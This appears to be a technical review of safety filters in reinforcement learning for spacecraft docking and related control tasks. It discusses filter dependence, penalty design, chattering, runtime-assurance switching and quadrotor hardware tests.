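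*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, applies the same rule by averaging test results within each training seed instead of counting 200 questions as 200 seeds. It then pairs the seeds that two conditions share and runs a permutation test on the paired differences. If the conditions did not differ, each seed's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a total at least as extreme as the observed one.

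Five seeds give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/32 = 0.0625$, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even if all five seeds agree. The smallest possible value is 0.031 with six seeds and 0.002 with ten. In a crossed design, the test can use one interaction per seed, calculated from the two agents that share that seed. Those two agents may not be much alike, because their training diverges as soon as the filter changes an action.

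The number of seeds also determines how small an effect an experiment can detect. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose it from the acceptable probabilities of error. Their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares how well different statistical tests work as the number of seeds changes. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 0.05 level is

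$$K \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds in each group. With a spread of 0.36, detecting a difference of 0.5 in success takes about 8 seeds per group, and detecting 0.25 takes about 33. Ten seeds are enough for the largest effects in the docking tables but not for most of the others.

However, an operator who plans to fly one finished policy with a particular filter needs many test episodes with that pair, and training more seeds would add nothing. The 2,000 test episodes with the keep-out zone are this kind of evidence, but they do not show how often training another agent would give an equally good result.

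## What the large docking ablation found

The docking results discussed so far come from an experiment with 880 trained agents. Hamilton and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in 2022 and presented it at a conference in 2023. Hamilton writes in his dissertation that the work was prompted partly by problems with earlier pendulum comparisons. In some of them, the pendulum started closer to upright for the safe method than for the ordinary one. When the starting conditions were the same, the safe method often learned more slowly.

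The study covers 88 combinations of task, filter, training configuration and algorithm. The two docking tasks account for 80, with four filters, five training configurations and two algorithms, and the pendulum, which has only one filter, accounts for the other eight. The study trained ten agents per combination, each with a different seed, and tested each agent for 100 episodes with its filter on and 100 with it off. Each average below comes from ten agents and 1,000 episodes, unless it combines several groups.

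Hamilton and colleagues give five answers:

- Agents sometimes become dependent on the filter they train with.
- Penalising violations without a filter trains the best agents. If training itself must be safe, the best choice is a filter with a penalty for interventions.
- The explicit simplex filter is the best one to train with.
- PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does.
- A well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration.

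The full results in the appendix support the first answer. The second and fifth answers depend on whether the filter stays on after training, and the evidence for the third and fourth is weak.

### When agents come to depend on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues test whether agents depend on the filter by switching it off and looking for a large drop in return and success. Their clearest example is PPO with an implicit simplex filter in two dimensions, where agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of tests with the same type of filter and 92% without it.

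The table gives the success rates of all PPO agents that trained with a working filter and recorded their proposed actions. It leaves out the three-dimensional implicit ASIF, which was faulty.

| Filter used in training | No penalty: filter on | No penalty: filter off | Penalty: filter on | Penalty: filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.882 | 0.892 |
| 2D explicit ASIF | 0.957 | 0.232 | 0.933 | 0.797 |
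| 2D implicit simplex | 0.920 | 0.341 | 0.731 | 0.460 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | 0.961 | 0.188 | 0.948 | 0.769 |
| 3D explicit simplex | 0.598 | 0.551 | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| 3D explicit ASIF | 0.676 | 0.538 | 0.886 | 0.891 |
| 3D implicit simplex | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.890 | 0.919 |

Without a penalty, three of the four filters produced strong dependence in two dimensions. The penalty reduced the drop in success each time.

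However, agents can depend on a filter for safety even when their success rate barely drops without it. Without the two-dimensional explicit simplex filter, the unpenalised agents that had used it docked almost as often, but they exceeded the speed limit on 155 of 230 steps and slowed down only near the end.

The three-dimensional example of 89% and 92% also reveals little about the filter's effect, because the filter intervened only once in 1,000 episodes. Both figures describe practically the same unfiltered flying, and different starting positions could easily explain the three-point gap. The agents clearly didn't need this filter, but the test doesn't show how they would cope with one that intervened more often.

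Hamilton and colleagues say that the random seed determines which agents become dependent, citing the larger standard deviations of the dependent groups. The figure for docking success (0.34 ± 0.47) does not support this. Each docking attempt either succeeds or fails, so the average alone determines the standard deviation, as it does for the other docking success figures. The returns also vary more (15.4 compared with 0.4), but this could come from differences between episodes. Results for each seed would show whether the seed is responsible.

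The paper also reports that agents depended more on the filter with PPO than with SAC. SAC agents almost never docked, so their success rate had little room to fall, and violations allow a better comparison. In two dimensions, SAC agents trained without a filter or penalty exceeded the speed limit on 32 to 42% of unfiltered steps, compared with 62 to 69% for those trained with a filter and no penalty. With PPO, the ranges were 37 to 51% and 67 to 93%. Both algorithms therefore produced agents that relied on the filter for safety, though the effect was somewhat larger with PPO.

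On the pendulum, agents that recorded their proposed actions hardly came to depend on the filter. Hamilton explains that the best way to balance a pendulum lies well inside its limits, so a good policy rarely triggers the filter. The best docking flights run close to the speed limit, where the filter is often active. For the SAC pendulum agents trained with a filter and no penalty, though, unfiltered episodes averaged 199.807 steps with a standard deviation of 6.1001, which fits a single fall after seven steps in 1,000 episodes.

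### Whether dependence is a fault

Some researchers accept a policy's dependence on the filter as part of the design. *Safety Filtering While Training* says this dependence is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. Oh and colleagues also intend to use the same filter in training and deployment, and their optimality theorem covers only that case. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls using the same filter in both critical. Its filter searches for a nearby action that a learned safety critic accepts and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. A policy that has adapted to this filter may not work well with one that corrects actions differently.

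The docking results partly support this view. With the filter on, the unpenalised ASIF agents had the highest success rates in two dimensions, and they also docked quickly. A deputy that starts 125 m away and flies straight in at the speed limit needs about 314 seconds to reach the 20 m line, if we ignore orbital forces. The explicit ASIF agents took 327 seconds on average. They flew almost as fast as the constraint allows because they kept thrusting and left the braking to the filter.

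Dependence on a filter becomes a problem when the filter fails or someone has to switch it off. The faulty three-dimensional implicit ASIF, for example, intervened on every step. With it on, agents trained with a violation penalty docked in only 3.4% of tests, and switching it off raised their success rate to 79.6%. PPO agents that had trained with the same filter never docked without it.

How much dependence is acceptable depends on how often the filter will be missing. If it is missing for a fraction $q$ of flights, the expected success rate is

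$$S = (1-q)\,S_{on} + q\,S_{off}$$

For the two-dimensional explicit ASIF, this gives a docking rate of $0.957 - 0.725q$ for unpenalised agents and $0.933 - 0.136q$ for penalised ones. The unpenalised agents dock more often if the filter is missing on fewer than about 4% of flights. That threshold is only illustrative, because their advantage of 0.024 with the filter on is far smaller than the variation between separately trained groups.

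The formula also treats all failures alike. When the unpenalised agents ran without the filter, their episodes ended after 137 steps on average, far short of the 1,000-step limit, so most of their failures were probably crashes. A mission that can retry a docking but cannot survive a crash should accept much less dependence on the filter than the formula suggests.

Hamilton adds that a backup usually performs worse than a trained policy, so an agent that often works near the limit should learn to handle it without the backup. This argument is strongest for simplex filters with crude backups. The success rates above suggest that an ASIF that makes small corrections may do little harm to task performance, but they don't measure fuel use.

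### How well the filters held the speed limit

The results for the unpenalised agents with the two-dimensional explicit ASIF look contradictory. These agents docked in 95.7% of tests, but their average return was −18.8, even though a successful docking should earn about 2.

The safety penalties in the test return can account for the gap. An average flight closes about 105 m of distance, which earns 1.3. Docking rewards minus failure penalties add an average of 0.9, and 288 interventions at 0.001 each subtract 0.3. The total is about 1.9, which leaves roughly 20.8 points unexplained. The only other term is the speeding penalty, which is 0.1 per step plus 0.1 for each metre per second over the limit.

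If the excess was tiny, the deputy must have spent about 200 of its 327 steps above the limit while the filter was on. This is an inference from the reward, because Hamilton and colleagues do not report violations for filtered flights. The flight time supports it, since agents that averaged 327 seconds cannot have flown much faster than a limit that allows a 314-second flight.

The same calculation, with no speeding, gives a return of 2.0 for the unpenalised agents with the implicit simplex filter, which matches their reported return. It gives about 195 steps of speeding with the implicit ASIF and about 240 with the explicit simplex filter, the latter nearly the same as the number of interventions. A simplex backup that aims exactly for the speed limit could end up just above it because of rounding or small errors in the time step.

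Slight speeding of this kind would not endanger the spacecraft, but it makes the return almost useless for comparing filters. An agent that docks quickly and barely exceeds the speed limit can score as badly as one that flies in at twice the limit and crashes.

The three-dimensional simplex filters seem to have been looser still. The explicit simplex filter never intervened in 1,000 test episodes with agents that had trained with a violation penalty and no filter. Without the filter, these agents exceeded the limit on about 0.9 steps per episode. A filter that never intervenes doesn't change the flight, so they must have broken the limit about as often while it was on. The three-dimensional implicit simplex filter also never intervened, and there were 0.9 violations per episode in the tests without it.

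The cause could be a tolerance in the filter or a mismatch between the limit it enforced and the limit the simulator used for scoring. Either way, the filters in the three-dimensional experiments did not enforce the stated constraint exactly.

### Ranking the filters

Agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter provide a fair test of how often each filter intervenes. They flew similarly in all four two-dimensional set-ups and, without a filter, exceeded the limit on only about one step per episode.

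| Filter added after training | Interventions per episode | Steps per episode, filter on | Steps per episode, filter off | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 1.0 | 763 | 759 | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| Explicit ASIF | 135.3 | 794 | 771 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
| Implicit simplex | 0.6 | 709 | 697 | 0.910 | 0.927 |
| Implicit ASIF | 138.2 | 751 | 734 | 0.781 | 0.755 |

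The ASIFs intervened on about 17 to 18% of steps in flights that would otherwise have broken the limit about once. They were much less permissive than the simplex filters, but success hardly changed and the episodes were only 2 to 3% longer. Frequent intervention therefore did little harm to the primary task when each correction was small.

Hamilton and colleagues rank the filters differently. They train PPO agents with each filter and a penalty for interventions, then test them with the filter off. The explicit simplex filter is clearly best on this test in two dimensions. The table also gives the share of steps over the limit for both algorithms.

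| Filter used in training, with penalty | PPO success, filter off | PPO steps over the limit, filter off | SAC steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0.892 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Explicit ASIF | 0.797 | 39% | 66% |
| Implicit simplex | 0.460 | 36% | 65% |
| Implicit ASIF | 0.769 | 43% | 64% |

They attribute the result to the variety of the training data. A simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent tries more actions itself. An ASIF guides the agent away from the boundary earlier, which can produce many near-identical samples. In their training curves, agents trained with ASIFs docked successfully earlier, but those trained with simplex filters reached higher returns.

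The penalty is another possible explanation. As noted earlier, a filter that let agents go just above the limit probably penalized them about a hundred times the stated 0.001 per intervention.

The SAC results fit this explanation closely. Unpenalised SAC agents tested with the two-dimensional explicit simplex filter had an average return of −14.6 and 148 interventions, which matches a deduction of 0.1 per intervention. With the other three filters, average returns were between −0.1 and 0.5, so those agents must rarely have exceeded the limit. The explicit simplex filter was also the only one whose penalised SAC agents learned to obey the limit without it.

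With PPO, the ASIFs also let unpenalised agents exceed the speed limit. But penalised agents could avoid the larger penalty by choosing actions that needed smaller corrections. With the explicit ASIF, the average correction fell from 0.91 to 0.27, and the returns suggest that the speeding almost disappeared. The filter still intervened on 199 of 512 steps. The agents had learned to rely on small corrections, which the 0.001 penalty did little to discourage.

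The explicit simplex filter may therefore have trained the most independent agents because it happened to come with an effective penalty. To test this, an engineer could train with all four filters, make sure each enforces the limit, and apply the same substantial penalty to every intervention. Until someone does, the result is not good evidence that ASIFs inherently make agents dependent on them. It is still a reason to try an explicit simplex filter first, and Dunlap and colleagues also found that filter the fastest to compute.

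The order also changes if the filter stays on. The penalised agents then docked in 93.3% and 94.8% of tests with the two ASIFs, 88.2% with the explicit simplex filter and 73.1% with the implicit one. Most of these gaps are within the variation between training groups.

### PPO and SAC

The fourth answer comes from an uneven comparison. PPO agents docked in up to 96% of tests, while no SAC group exceeded 11%. In two dimensions with the filter on, every group of SAC agents averaged more than 900 of the 1,000 available steps. Most never reached the chief, so the docking results cannot show how a filter affects SAC on a task it has learned.

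Hamilton and colleagues say that the designers of the environment chose the reward values for PPO, which helps explain why SAC struggled. They also suggest that a filter interferes with SAC's exploration because it stops unsafe actions from taking effect. Without a penalty, nothing in the data distinguishes those actions from safe ones.

The size of SAC's entropy bonus may be a simpler reason. The listed entropy coefficient is 0.2. In standard SAC, a policy that picks its thrust uniformly at random on two axes, each between −1 and 1, receives a bonus of

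$$0.2 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.28$$

at every step. Closing at 0.4 m/s earns just 0.005 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long future of random thrusting is worth up to about 28 points, whereas docking earns 1 point and ends the episode. If the software used the standard form of SAC, an agent would have had a strong incentive to stay in flight.

This would also explain why SAC succeeded on the pendulum, where each step earns up to 5 points, far more than the entropy bonus. The explanation is untested, but it would be easy to check by running SAC with a much smaller entropy coefficient.

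The pendulum is the only task that both algorithms learned, and the filter gave neither a lasting benefit. Excluding agents that recorded corrected actions, which failed with PPO, final returns with the filter on differed by about one point out of 1,000 between training configurations. The reported advantage for PPO is faster learning. But PPO trained for 400,000 steps and SAC for 16,000, with different discount factors, so the learning curves do not isolate the effect of being on-policy.

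### Reward shaping and safe exploration

Readers can check the second and fifth answers by averaging the PPO success rates over the filters. The two-dimensional averages cover all four filters, and the three-dimensional averages leave out the faulty implicit ASIF.

| Training | 2D, filter off | 2D, filter on | 3D, filter off | 3D, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
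| No filter, violations penalised | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Filter, interventions penalised | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When agents are tested with the filter off, training with a penalty affects success far more than training with a filter. In two dimensions, the penalty raises success by 0.44 for agents trained without a filter and by 0.33 for those trained with one. Training with a filter raises success by 0.07 when there is no penalty and lowers it by 0.03 when there is one. In three dimensions, the filter helps more, but the penalty still has the larger effect.

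Hamilton and colleagues define the most effective training configuration as the one that produces the best agents without a filter. That definition is sensible for a policy that will run without one, but the two-dimensional ranking changes for a policy that will always have its filter. Training with a filter and no penalty comes first, with a success rate of 0.92, and training with only a violation penalty falls to third, at 0.76. On average across the rows, training with a filter adds 0.21 to the success rate, while a penalty adds only 0.05.

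The three-dimensional results do not show the same reversal. The penalty remains more important even with the filter on, perhaps because the looser filters left the agent more control over its speed. The advice to penalise interventions is therefore better supported than the general claim that reward shaping beats safe exploration. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty came first or second in every column.

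These averages still include different penalties, for violations in one group and for interventions in the other. Averaging also leaves some variation between training groups, so gaps below about 0.15 are weak evidence.

### The missing fuel figures

The study did not report fuel use, so it cannot show how much the filter affects it. It does record episode length, a rough measure of time.

By that measure, penalised agents did much worse. With the filter on, they took 710 steps with the two-dimensional explicit simplex filter, compared with 349 for unpenalised agents, and 512 with the explicit ASIF, compared with 327. Some of the extra time comes from failed episodes that ran to the limit, but with success rates around 90%, most of it must come from slower flying.

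Slower flights might also have saved fuel. For a smooth, straight 105 m descent from directly above the chief, the formula used earlier for orbital crossings gives a delta-v of about 0.9 m/s if the flight takes 327 seconds and 0.6 m/s if it takes 710. Real agents could have lost this saving by firing their thrusters back and forth.

The size of the corrections suggests that the choice of filter could also affect fuel use, which success rates don't measure. For SAC agents in two dimensions, the average correction was about 2.0 with the implicit simplex filter and about 0.4 with the others. SAC's proposals cannot be larger than 1.41 across two axes, so a correction of 2.0 means that the backup was applying a thrust of at least 0.6, roughly in the opposite direction to the proposal.

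Dunlap and colleagues, from the same group, did measure fuel in a later inspection study. They used an explicit ASIF instead of the simplex filter recommended for training in the ablation, because an ASIF can enforce many constraints at once. The study tested only that type of filter, so it does not provide the fuel figures missing for the others.

### Later ablations

None of the later studies discussed here repeats the docking runs, but several test parts of the result on other systems. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work. *Safety Filtering While Training* varied it for a quadrotor and found that a tenfold increase removed the difference in return between flying with and without the filter. This supports the idea that much of the dependence on the filter in docking came from the weak penalty rather than the type of filter.

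When Haroon and colleagues removed both the filter and its penalty from training, control became less steady and the sampling intervals became shorter. Their measure of how far the system strayed rose from 2.95 to 5.81 on the cart-pole and from 2.33 to 6.99 on the quadrotor.

Penalties also matter when the filter itself learns. Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum penalty used to train their filter. Cutting it to a quarter of its original value made the system less safe and its worst violations larger. Doubling the original value left the safety rate unchanged and slightly lowered the return.

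Haroon and colleagues also fixed the sampling interval near the average that their agents had learned, and trained new agents to learn only the control action. On the pendulum, the filter then intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the result was practically the backup controller running at its shortest interval. The system stayed under control, but the learned policy contributed little to that control.

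## Lowering the cost and confirming it on hardware

When a filter increases fuel use or task time, the log usually shows which part to change. The table lists four common symptoms, each with a check to run before changing anything, because the cause may be outside the filter.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many interventions, but few near a violation | A safe set that is too small, or a barrier gain that is too low | Simulate each blocked action, followed by the best known escape. If the escape fails, the filter was right to intervene |
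| Corrections that switch on and off every few steps | A policy that keeps proposing blocked actions | Run the policy with the filter off. If the commands still jump about, the cause is the policy or its sensors |
| One takeover that lasts for the rest of the episode | A poor backup controller or release rule | While the backup is in control, test whether the policy's proposals would pass |
| Long episodes at a low, steady speed | A speed limit that is too low | Compare the speed with the limit. A vehicle well below it is slow for another reason |

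### Interventions with no violation near

If the escapes usually succeed, the filter is blocking safe actions. With a simplex filter, this means the safe set is too small. Suppose a car's filter assumes braking of 0.8 m/s² when the brakes can deliver 1 m/s². At 6 m/s, it reserves 22.5 m for stopping, although 18 m would be enough. Using the true figure enlarges the safe set but removes a margin that might have been needed on a wet road. Simulating the backup from states outside a precomputed safe set enlarges the set while keeping that margin, but it requires the longer computing time of an implicit filter.

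An ASIF can intervene too early even when its safe set is as large as possible. In that case, raising the barrier gain corrects the problem. At a gain of 0.1 per second, the docking filter limits a deputy at rest 100 m from the chief to an acceleration of 0.041 m/s², half of what its thrusters can deliver. At a gain of 1 per second, the deputy can use full thrust until its speed is within about 0.084 m/s of the speed limit.

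A higher gain makes the filter more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the policy keeps pushing against the speed limit, and each second's velocity measurement has a random error of about 0.01 m/s. The filter turns each error into thrust, in proportion to the gain. With perfect measurements, following the limit from 100 m to 20 m takes 0.16 m/s of braking. With the errors, it takes about 0.25 m/s at a gain of 0.1 and about 2.9 m/s at a gain of 1, ignoring orbital forces. The higher gain shortens the approach by only about eight seconds, so improving the velocity estimates should come before raising the gain.

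The gain can also determine whether the system reaches its goal. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, studied a two-dimensional linear system with one straight constraint and a controller that brings the system to the origin when unfiltered. Even in this simple case, the filtered system can oscillate or diverge without breaking the constraint. For some parameters, it still settles at the origin from every starting point. For all others, the filter creates an extra equilibrium on the edge of the safe set, and only some starting points lead to the origin. The gain affects which starting points do, so an engineer who changes it should repeat the success tests over the full range of starting points.

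Two other papers make this tuning more systematic. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a barrier function on a precomputed invariant set, so that one parameter sets how early the filter acts without shrinking the set. The method also guarantees that the system returns to the set if something pushes it out. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) jointly optimises the primary controller, the function $\alpha$ and the weights on different components of the correction. This can fix problems caused by their interaction, but the designer must be able to change the controller.

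### Chattering

Chattering is a rapid alternation between the policy's action and the filter's. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes how it starts: the policy steers towards a boundary, and the filter blocks the approach and may push the system back. The policy's next action is then safe, so the filter lets it through, and the system approaches the boundary again. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because engineers usually estimate the filter's model error from gentler commands, and the error may be larger when the inputs change rapidly.

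*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) shows how a policy can cause this. A humanoid robot had to copy a motion that took its hand into an obstacle. The filter held the hand back, the resulting tracking error made the policy reach forward again, and the robot oscillated violently. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the policy to account for the filter.

Penalising corrections during training works in a similar way. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports that, in real flights, the rate at which commands changed was up to 35% lower for agents trained with filtered actions, a correction penalty and safe starts than for plain PPO agents, though the flights did not test the penalty alone. A correction penalty can also miss part of the conflict if the filter can relax its constraints, because when the policy pushes harder, the filter may relax a constraint further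 instead of making a larger correction. The log should therefore record how far the filter relaxes each constraint.

Measurement noise, like a policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions, can trigger the safety filter repeatedly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch a constraint on and off many times, which wears out actuators. Retraining the policy will not help much if measurement noise is causing the switching.

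#### Weighing several future corrections

An ordinary predictive filter plans a whole safe trajectory but minimises only the first correction. It may therefore let the system come very close to a boundary and then need a large correction to keep it inside. The multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues minimises the next $M$ corrections together:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\, \|u_j - \pi(s_j)\|^2$$

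Here $\pi(s_j)$ is the action the policy is expected to propose $j$ steps ahead, and the weights $w_j$ set how much each future correction counts. With $M = 1$, this is the ordinary filter.

Suppose a vehicle is 1.5 m/s below its speed limit and the policy wants to add 1 m/s at every step. The ordinary filter lets it add 1, then 0.5, then nothing. With $M = 3$ and equal weights, the filter plans to add 0.5 m/s in each of the next three steps. It executes the first of these and plans again with 1 m/s of margin left, so the vehicle adds 0.5, 0.33, 0.22 and so on. In this example, the longer horizon acts like a barrier gain of $1/M$ per step. It also has a similar drawback: the filter starts correcting when the margin falls below 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, so it intervenes more often, though by smaller amounts.

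The constraints stay the same, so the original guarantee still holds. If the filter can find a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step, as long as the model errors stay within the assumed bound. But, like gatekeeper, the filter has to simulate the policy several steps ahead at every decision. The simulation also leaves out the filter's corrections, so its predictions are less accurate when those corrections are large.

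On a Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotor flying close to a constraint boundary, the filter with $M = 10$ reduced the average peak-to-peak oscillation by 78%, from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Oscillation measures the drone's movement, so the saving in motor energy could be larger or smaller. A long horizon may not be necessary, since a horizon of two steps in the later training study reduced chattering for every version of the agent and added little computing time.

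#### Other ways to smooth the commands

A simpler option is to penalise changes in the command within the filter's optimisation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that this also alters rapid commands that are safe. Their objection is fair if the filter is supposed to leave safe actions alone, but it matters less where wear is the main concern. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) instead replaces the abrupt switch between normal and safe modes with a gradual blend.

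Smoothing added outside the filter can be dangerous. In *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), standard barrier filters that used raw measurements chattered and kept the system safe in only 64% of runs. An external pre-filter eliminated the chattering, but none of its runs were safe, because the command no longer appeared in the barrier condition and the filter could no longer control the system. The paper's own design, which includes memory in the barrier function, was safe in every run with well-chosen settings and a 5 cm buffer. Studies that report a chattering score should therefore always report the violation rate with it.

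### A backup that keeps control

If the policy's proposed actions would pass the filter's test while the backup is in control, the release rule is the problem. A latched filter may return control only under a condition that the backup never reaches, such as a complete stop in an orbit where the spacecraft keeps drifting. If the proposed actions would fail the test, the backup may be holding the system at the edge of the safe set, where almost any other action is unsafe. This happens when the backup's target speed is exactly the speed limit.

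A common remedy is a release rule with a margin. The backup takes over when the safety margin $h$ reaches zero, but returns control only once $h$ has grown to some positive value $\delta$. This prevents the filter from switching back and forth at every step, but it doesn't necessarily save fuel. Suppose that after each release the policy accelerates at $a_1$ until the backup takes over and brakes at $a_2$. Ignoring the slow change in the speed limit, each cycle uses $2\delta$ of delta-v and lasts $\delta/a_1 + \delta/a_2$ seconds. The fuel used per second is

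$$\frac{2\delta}{\delta/a_1 + \delta/a_2} = \frac{2a_1a_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

which does not depend on $\delta$. If the policy accelerates at 0.01 m/s² and the backup brakes at full thrust, the deputy uses about 1.8 m/s every 100 seconds, whether $\delta$ is 0.02 or 0.1 m/s. The wider margin means a fifth as many switches, so it reduces wear, but it also lowers the average speed. To save fuel, the policy has to stop pushing against the limit.

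The choice of backup matters most when the backup stays in control for a long time. Suppose a fault makes the filter hold a deputy at a point 50 m directly above the chief. Cancelling the outward push takes 0.97 m/s of delta-v per orbit. A single burn of 0.10 m/s along the track would put the deputy on an elliptical parking orbit. Holding position uses more delta-v than that burn after about 11 minutes.

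The ellipse takes the deputy up to 100 m ahead of and behind the chief, so the backup needs more free space and may interrupt an inspection. The backup must also meet all the other constraints, such as keeping a camera pointed away from the Sun. For short interventions, a backup that only slows the deputy slightly usually carries a smaller penalty.

### Long, slow episodes

Before raising a speed limit, an engineer should check that the vehicle flies close to it. The docking agents that trained with the explicit simplex filter and a penalty took 710 steps on average, although a flight at the limit would take about 314. A higher limit would not have made those agents much faster, because they had learned to fly slowly.

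If a vehicle does follow the limit, its thrusters determine how far the limit can be raised. The docking limit is $0.2 + 2nd$, and the inspection study used $0.2 + 7.5nd$. Under the control invariance condition given earlier, following the steeper limit requires about 0.018 m/s² of acceleration within 200 m of the chief, and the thrusters can deliver 0.083 m/s². The deputy could therefore follow it safely if its model is accurate.

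With the steeper limit, a straight approach from 100 m to 20 m takes about 137 seconds instead of 255. But the top speed rises from about 0.40 to 0.93 m/s, so speeding up and later stopping uses about 1.9 m/s of delta-v instead of 0.8, which more than doubles the fuel. These figures again ignore orbital forces. The limit also exists to reduce the damage if something fails, and being able to brake in time doesn't help if the thrusters have failed. Whoever is responsible for that risk should approve the change.

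### Treating the switch as an optimisation problem

A designer can let a learning algorithm decide when to switch, instead of adjusting a switching filter by hand. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) start with a system that has $n$ possible states. At each step, a switching policy chooses between an untrusted controller and a safe one. The policy should maximise a reward, such as 1 for every step that uses the untrusted controller, while never letting the system enter an unsafe state.

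Standard reinforcement learning cannot enforce "never", so they convert the constraint into a penalty. The reward must be zero or positive everywhere, with a maximum of $r_{max}$. In every unsafe state, they replace it with

$$p = -\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

This works because an optimal switching policy needs only the current state and no random choices. If such a policy ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than $n$ steps, since otherwise it would revisit a safe state and repeat the same loop forever. The discounted penalty then exceeds $r_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most that all other rewards could add up to. Every unsafe policy therefore has a negative return, while every safe policy has a return of at least zero. If a safe policy exists, the best policy under the new reward is also the best safe policy under the old one.

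The formula becomes impractical for large systems. With a million states and $\gamma = 0.995$, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues used the maximum episode length instead of $n$, which covers any violation within an episode. The penalty is then about −424 for episodes of 150 steps and −1,485 for episodes of 400.

#### The tests

The switching policies were trained with PPO for 4 million simulated steps in each of five scenarios where vehicles follow a leader. The comparison filter computes the states that the untrusted controller could reach within a given time and switches away from it if any are unsafe. The table shows how often each version used the untrusted controller, averaged over 100 trials with random settings.

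| Scenario | Reachability filter | Learned switch, rewarded for using the untrusted controller | Learned switch, rewarded for holding position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% | 5.6% |
| Steered vehicle | 7.4% | 56.6% | 13.3% |
| Steered vehicle with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% | 47.2% |

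The learned switch used the untrusted controller much more than the reachability filter did in three scenarios and less in the other two. Miller and colleagues conclude that training found a safe but suboptimal policy in those two. Their theorem covers only the true optimum, which PPO may not reach, so they tested the network after each round of training and kept the best version that had been safe in those tests. No version in the table broke a constraint, but 100 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%. A switch of this kind needs much more testing, or a conventional filter behind it.

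The last column shows that how often a filter uses the untrusted controller is a poor measure of performance, since rare intervention is an advantage only if that controller is good at the task. In cruise control, the switch that was rewarded for holding position used the safe controller 94% of the time. The untrusted controller always applied full acceleration or full braking, while the safe one responded in proportion to the error.

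#### Using fuel as the objective

Miller and colleagues mention fuel as a possible objective but don't test it. In cruise control, the safe controller would probably do better on fuel too, because the untrusted one uses full effort at every step.

Fuel can't simply replace the original reward, because a cost is negative and the proof requires rewards of at least zero. Adding a constant fixes this. In the docking task, full thrust on all three axes uses 0.25 m/s of delta-v per one-second step, so the reward could be

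$$r_t = 0.25 - \Delta v_t$$

If the episode ends at docking, the agent misses the constant 0.25 for every remaining step, so it gets more reward by staying away. The simulation therefore has to keep adding the constant to the reward after docking, up to a fixed time.

Even then, the safe behaviour that uses the least fuel may be to drift forever on a parking orbit, so the reward must also include the task. Making docking a hard requirement, like safety, would not work with this method. Miller and colleagues show that there may then be no best policy, because in some cases an agent that must eventually reach a goal can always earn slightly more reward by delaying again.

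### Tests with quadrotors in place of spacecraft

A simulated saving can disappear on hardware, where sensors are noisy and commands arrive late. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested inspection policies with an explicit ASIF by flying quadrotors in a cage. The policies had trained without the filter. A computer simulated the spacecraft, and a quadrotor followed the simulated path, with 1 m in the laboratory representing 65 m in space in most tests.

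The researchers recorded the inspected points, thrust and delta-v. In one comparison, they ran the same policy from the same start with and without the filter. The filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits, which brought the deputy slightly closer to the chief. With the filter, the deputy used 10 m/s less delta-v but did not inspect every point.

This is weak evidence that the filter saves fuel, because it comes from one pair of flights and the filtered flight achieved less. Without the filter, the deputy inspected almost all the points within 350 seconds using under 5 m/s, then used much of its remaining fuel looking for the last few. The choice of policy also mattered more than the filter. In simulation, this policy averaged 73.6 m/s, while the best policy with extra sensors averaged 10.0 m/s and succeeded more often.

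The comparison was also open-loop. The policy and filter received the simulated state rather than the quadrotor's measured state, so the quadrotor's actual flight could not affect the commanded thrust. The delta-v figures are therefore simulation results.

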